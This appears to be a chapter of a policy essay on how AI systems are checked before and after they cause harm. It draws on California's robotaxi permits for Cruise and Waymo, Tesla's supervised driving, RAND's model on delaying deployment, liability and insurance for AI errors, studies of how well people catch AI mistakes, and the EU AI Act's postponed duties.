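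The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital that buys a sepsis model holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast AI progress, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

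Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures are weak evidence of risky use. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but many of the uses were tasks such as transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation to stop doctors from handing their decisions to AI.

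Neither survey shows doctors letting a chatbot decide, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about decisions. But the AI Futures Project is right about advice, which can spread without any institution approving it.

By 2026 the argument had shifted a little. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the framework holds unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect organisations to change more slowly than the technology, but they warn against protecting the status quo for its own sake, citing as one example resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans".

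### Permission to drive

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for self-driving cars in stages, first for testing with a person at the wheel, then for testing without one, and finally for public use. Companies have to describe their tests and certify that their cars are safe, but the state set no maximum crash rate when it licensed its first robotaxis.

In August 2023 another state agency let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet, according to Koopman (2024), an expert on automated vehicle safety. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car then drove about 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned beneath it, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

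The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its owner, General Motors, closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise got its permit before its cars were reliable, but the permit system let California stop them 22 days after the crash. Michigan took 22 months to switch off its automatic fraud findings. A crash on a city street is hard to overlook, and the DMV didn't have to wait for a court.

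Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Fortune reported the analysis in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

California could not have asked for this evidence in advance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that proving safety by test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. At the time, US roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse than human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo's mileage provides strong evidence about injuries and much weaker evidence about deaths. The trial of the AI eye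 test needed only 900 patients because eye disease is common among people with diabetes.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are chosen. According to Koopman, a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, and the death rate per mile varies 3.4-fold between American states. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post, Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, and that any software update could make the earlier record a poor guide to the car's current safety.

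Average safety can also improve while some people face more risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Koopman and Widen therefore want driverless cars to meet further conditions, including not transferring risk to vulnerable people and not driving negligently.

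Waymo's trouble on freeways fits this criticism. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo says nobody was hurt. In slides about an earlier robotaxi incident, Koopman questions whether the absence of injuries made it safe.

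The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them driving into highway construction zones, but the correction evidently did not work. Later in November, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the recalls had no fix yet. A regulator can order a company to correct a fault, but neither may know whether the correction works until the cars meet the same situation again.

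The freeway order was narrower than the action against Cruise. It let Waymo keep driving on city streets, where its record is strong, and the company can return to California's freeways once it shows the DMV it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

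### Tesla keeps a driver in charge

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Because the law treats the owner as the driver, Tesla could sell the software in California without the permit Waymo needs. When Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, Texas did not yet require a state permit, and Tesla put an employee in the passenger seat.

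Of the two companies, Tesla looks more like a low-end disruptor. Its cars rely mainly on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and expensive laser sensors. Tesla sells an incomplete product to ordinary car owners in the hope of improving it until it needs no driver. Waymo waited until its cars could operate without a driver and then started in a few cities.

Drivers do not always supervise the systems that assist them. In 2024 the federal road safety agency reported at least 13 fatal crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older system, in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. American law accepts supervision by a driver in place of a test of the system, and does the same with supervision by clinicians for some software that advises them. It does so without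 finding out how well drivers or clinicians supervise.

### Would waiting cost more lives?

The best-known argument for an early launch is *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the research organisation RAND. It describes a model in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two policies in 500 possible futures. One policy allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

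In one comparison, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, those cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting does not save more lives over the long term in any of the futures examined.

Almost all the benefit comes from the later years. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year. Cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of the miles would save 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% would save 28,800. Reaching the second situation a year sooner is worth as much as 144 years of the first.

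RAND's conclusion therefore depends on whether an early launch makes the cars improve and spread sooner. The model takes the rates of improvement and adoption as inputs and, RAND says, does not predict them. The two policies could have about the same results if cars improved rapidly without many of them on the road, but RAND considered such improvement implausible.

Waymo's experience suggests that a company can make its cars far more than 10% safer than human drivers with only a small fleet. Its cars have driven 270 million miles, less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year, and their 82% reduction in injury crashes falls between RAND's two stricter standards. However, those miles were still driven on public roads, and the 82% figure measures injury crashes rather than deaths.

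RAND's reasoning could also justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. In the example above, cars that were 10% more dangerous would cause 200 extra deaths a year, but releasing them would still save lives overall if it brought the later benefits forward by a year. Kalra and Groves don't propose this, and most people would object to it because those who died would not be the ones the cars later saved.

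Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between the two policies. For Waymo's cars on city streets, the question is now how much safety Americans lose by delay. The argument applies poorly to benefit claims, because a city can't learn from hidden errors the way a car company learns from crashes.

### When damages make a deployer careful

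Damages raise the share of harm that a deployer bears, and so lower the error rate it will tolerate. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that liability can work better than regulation because companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and because courts have to act only when something has gone wrong. But liability fails if victims don't sue or the company can't pay.

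A court could make up for victims who never sue by awarding the others more than they lost, but it would have to know how many victims had not sued.

A small company has another reason to be careless. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets sells a system that has a 1% chance each year of doing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50,000. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk would be worth $2.5 million a year to society but only $25,000 to the company, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance can help if the cover is large enough. California required robotaxi companies to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, but Cruise's settlement with one pedestrian was roughly $10 million.

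Large companies can pay damages, but the verdict may come years after the harm. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured her boyfriend. A sum that large gives any carmaker a reason to be careful, but Tesla sold millions of cars in the more than six years between the crash and the verdict.

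A new EU directive will make such claims easier to win for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume that the software was defective when its complexity makes this too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help someone hurt by a faulty diagnostic tool but not someone wrongly refused a loan. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

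### Insurers step back, or test first

Insurers could make deployers more careful before harm occurs by charging more to cover risky systems, but several have tried to avoid the risk instead. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

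Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurance works best when claims are independent, but thousands of organisations may rely on the same AI model.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay if a chatbot performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its cover to a safety standard and audits. Catalini and colleagues expect this business to grow, with more companies selling AI's results together with a guarantee against failure.

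An insurance exclusion for AI errors makes a wealthy hospital more careful, because the hospital has to pay for those errors itself, but it may leave a poorer hospital's patients with no compensation. A policy that begins with a test of the AI works more like a licence, and the insurer loses money if the test is too easy. But an insurer covers only what its client might have to pay, so it has no financial reason to look for errors that victims never discover.

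### How well do people catch AI's mistakes?

Laws and companies often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

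The readers could see the whole image, so they had the information they needed to reject the false ratings. A caseworker who sees only a risk score has much less information with which to spot an error. Kate Goddard and colleagues found in a 2012 review, mostly of medical studies, that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

People can also trust AI too little. In an experiment with 180 radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that an AI system more accurate than most of them did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did help where people alone were better than the AI.

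Reviewers may do worse as the AI improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters who believed they had a very good system put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those who believed theirs was mediocre.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model a person who has to make an effort to learn which choice is best. The person has less reason to make that effort when a good AI will probably choose well anyway.

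A more accurate AI can lead to more wrong decisions if its reviewer stops checking carefully. Suppose careful checking takes $2 worth of effort per case and finds half the errors, and the reviewer gets $60 worth of credit for each error caught. If the AI gets 8% of cases wrong, checking brings the reviewer an average of $2.40 per case, so it is worth the effort, and 4% of decisions remain wrong. If the AI's error rate falls to 5%, checking brings only $1.50 per case, so the reviewer stops and 5% of decisions remain wrong.

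Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that an organisation that needs a person's effort may do better to give that person the final say, or even spend less on making the AI reliable. It could also reward the person for checking. Airports do something like this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could mix known errors into its caseworkers' files, which would also measure how many errors they miss.

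In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they mostly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that people fail to catch the errors, and that human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could adopt it.

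A human reviewer can also end up with the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The employee who was supposed to take over had been watching a phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its test drivers, but prosecutors charged only the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for real control. Someone must have enough information, authority, independence and time to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and must have something to lose by failing to act. Uber's employee could stop the car, but hours in which nothing happened had made it harder to notice danger. Australia's tribunals could reverse a Robodebt debt but not stop the scheme.

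Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose publishing how many decisions change after someone challenges them. That number is useful but ambiguous, because few changes could mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers are timid. Mixing in known errors would help tell the two apart.

### Rules that have not started yet

The EU's AI Act would require evidence before AI is used in much of the high-stakes work discussed so far, including decisions on credit and public benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, show suitable accuracy and design their systems so that people can oversee them. In many areas, though, suppliers may assess their own products. Under the act, overseers should also be aware that people tend to rely too much on machines, though awareness alone is unlikely to prevent this.

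These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. They were postponed partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

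Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the duties start. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named the act as one of the limits on high-risk AI, but its main duties for such systems still do not apply.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave American federal agencies a year to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI, including testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies are supposed to stop using any system that doesn't comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies or the states, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud-detection system.

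### Before harm or after it

Only a few of these checks can stop an unreliable system before it hurts anyone. One is the FDA's requirement that the eye test go through a trial with targets set in advance. An insurer can provide a similar check on a smaller scale by testing a system before covering it, and the EU's duties could also provide one once they apply. Human review can prevent harm in a particular case, but only if the reviewer notices the error.

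California's permits, like recalls and lawsuits, have mostly worked after something went wrong. They are still valuable because a state that can withdraw permission within weeks limits how many people a bad system can hurt. Fear of damages can make a company careful beforehand, provided it expects victims to find out and expects to be able to pay.

The checks made before a product is used mostly depend on it having a declared purpose. A company that sells software to diagnose eye disease needs the FDA's permission, but a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot does not, even if doctors ask the chatbot about their patients. When doctors do this, the remaining safeguards are their own judgement and the possibility of a malpractice suit.
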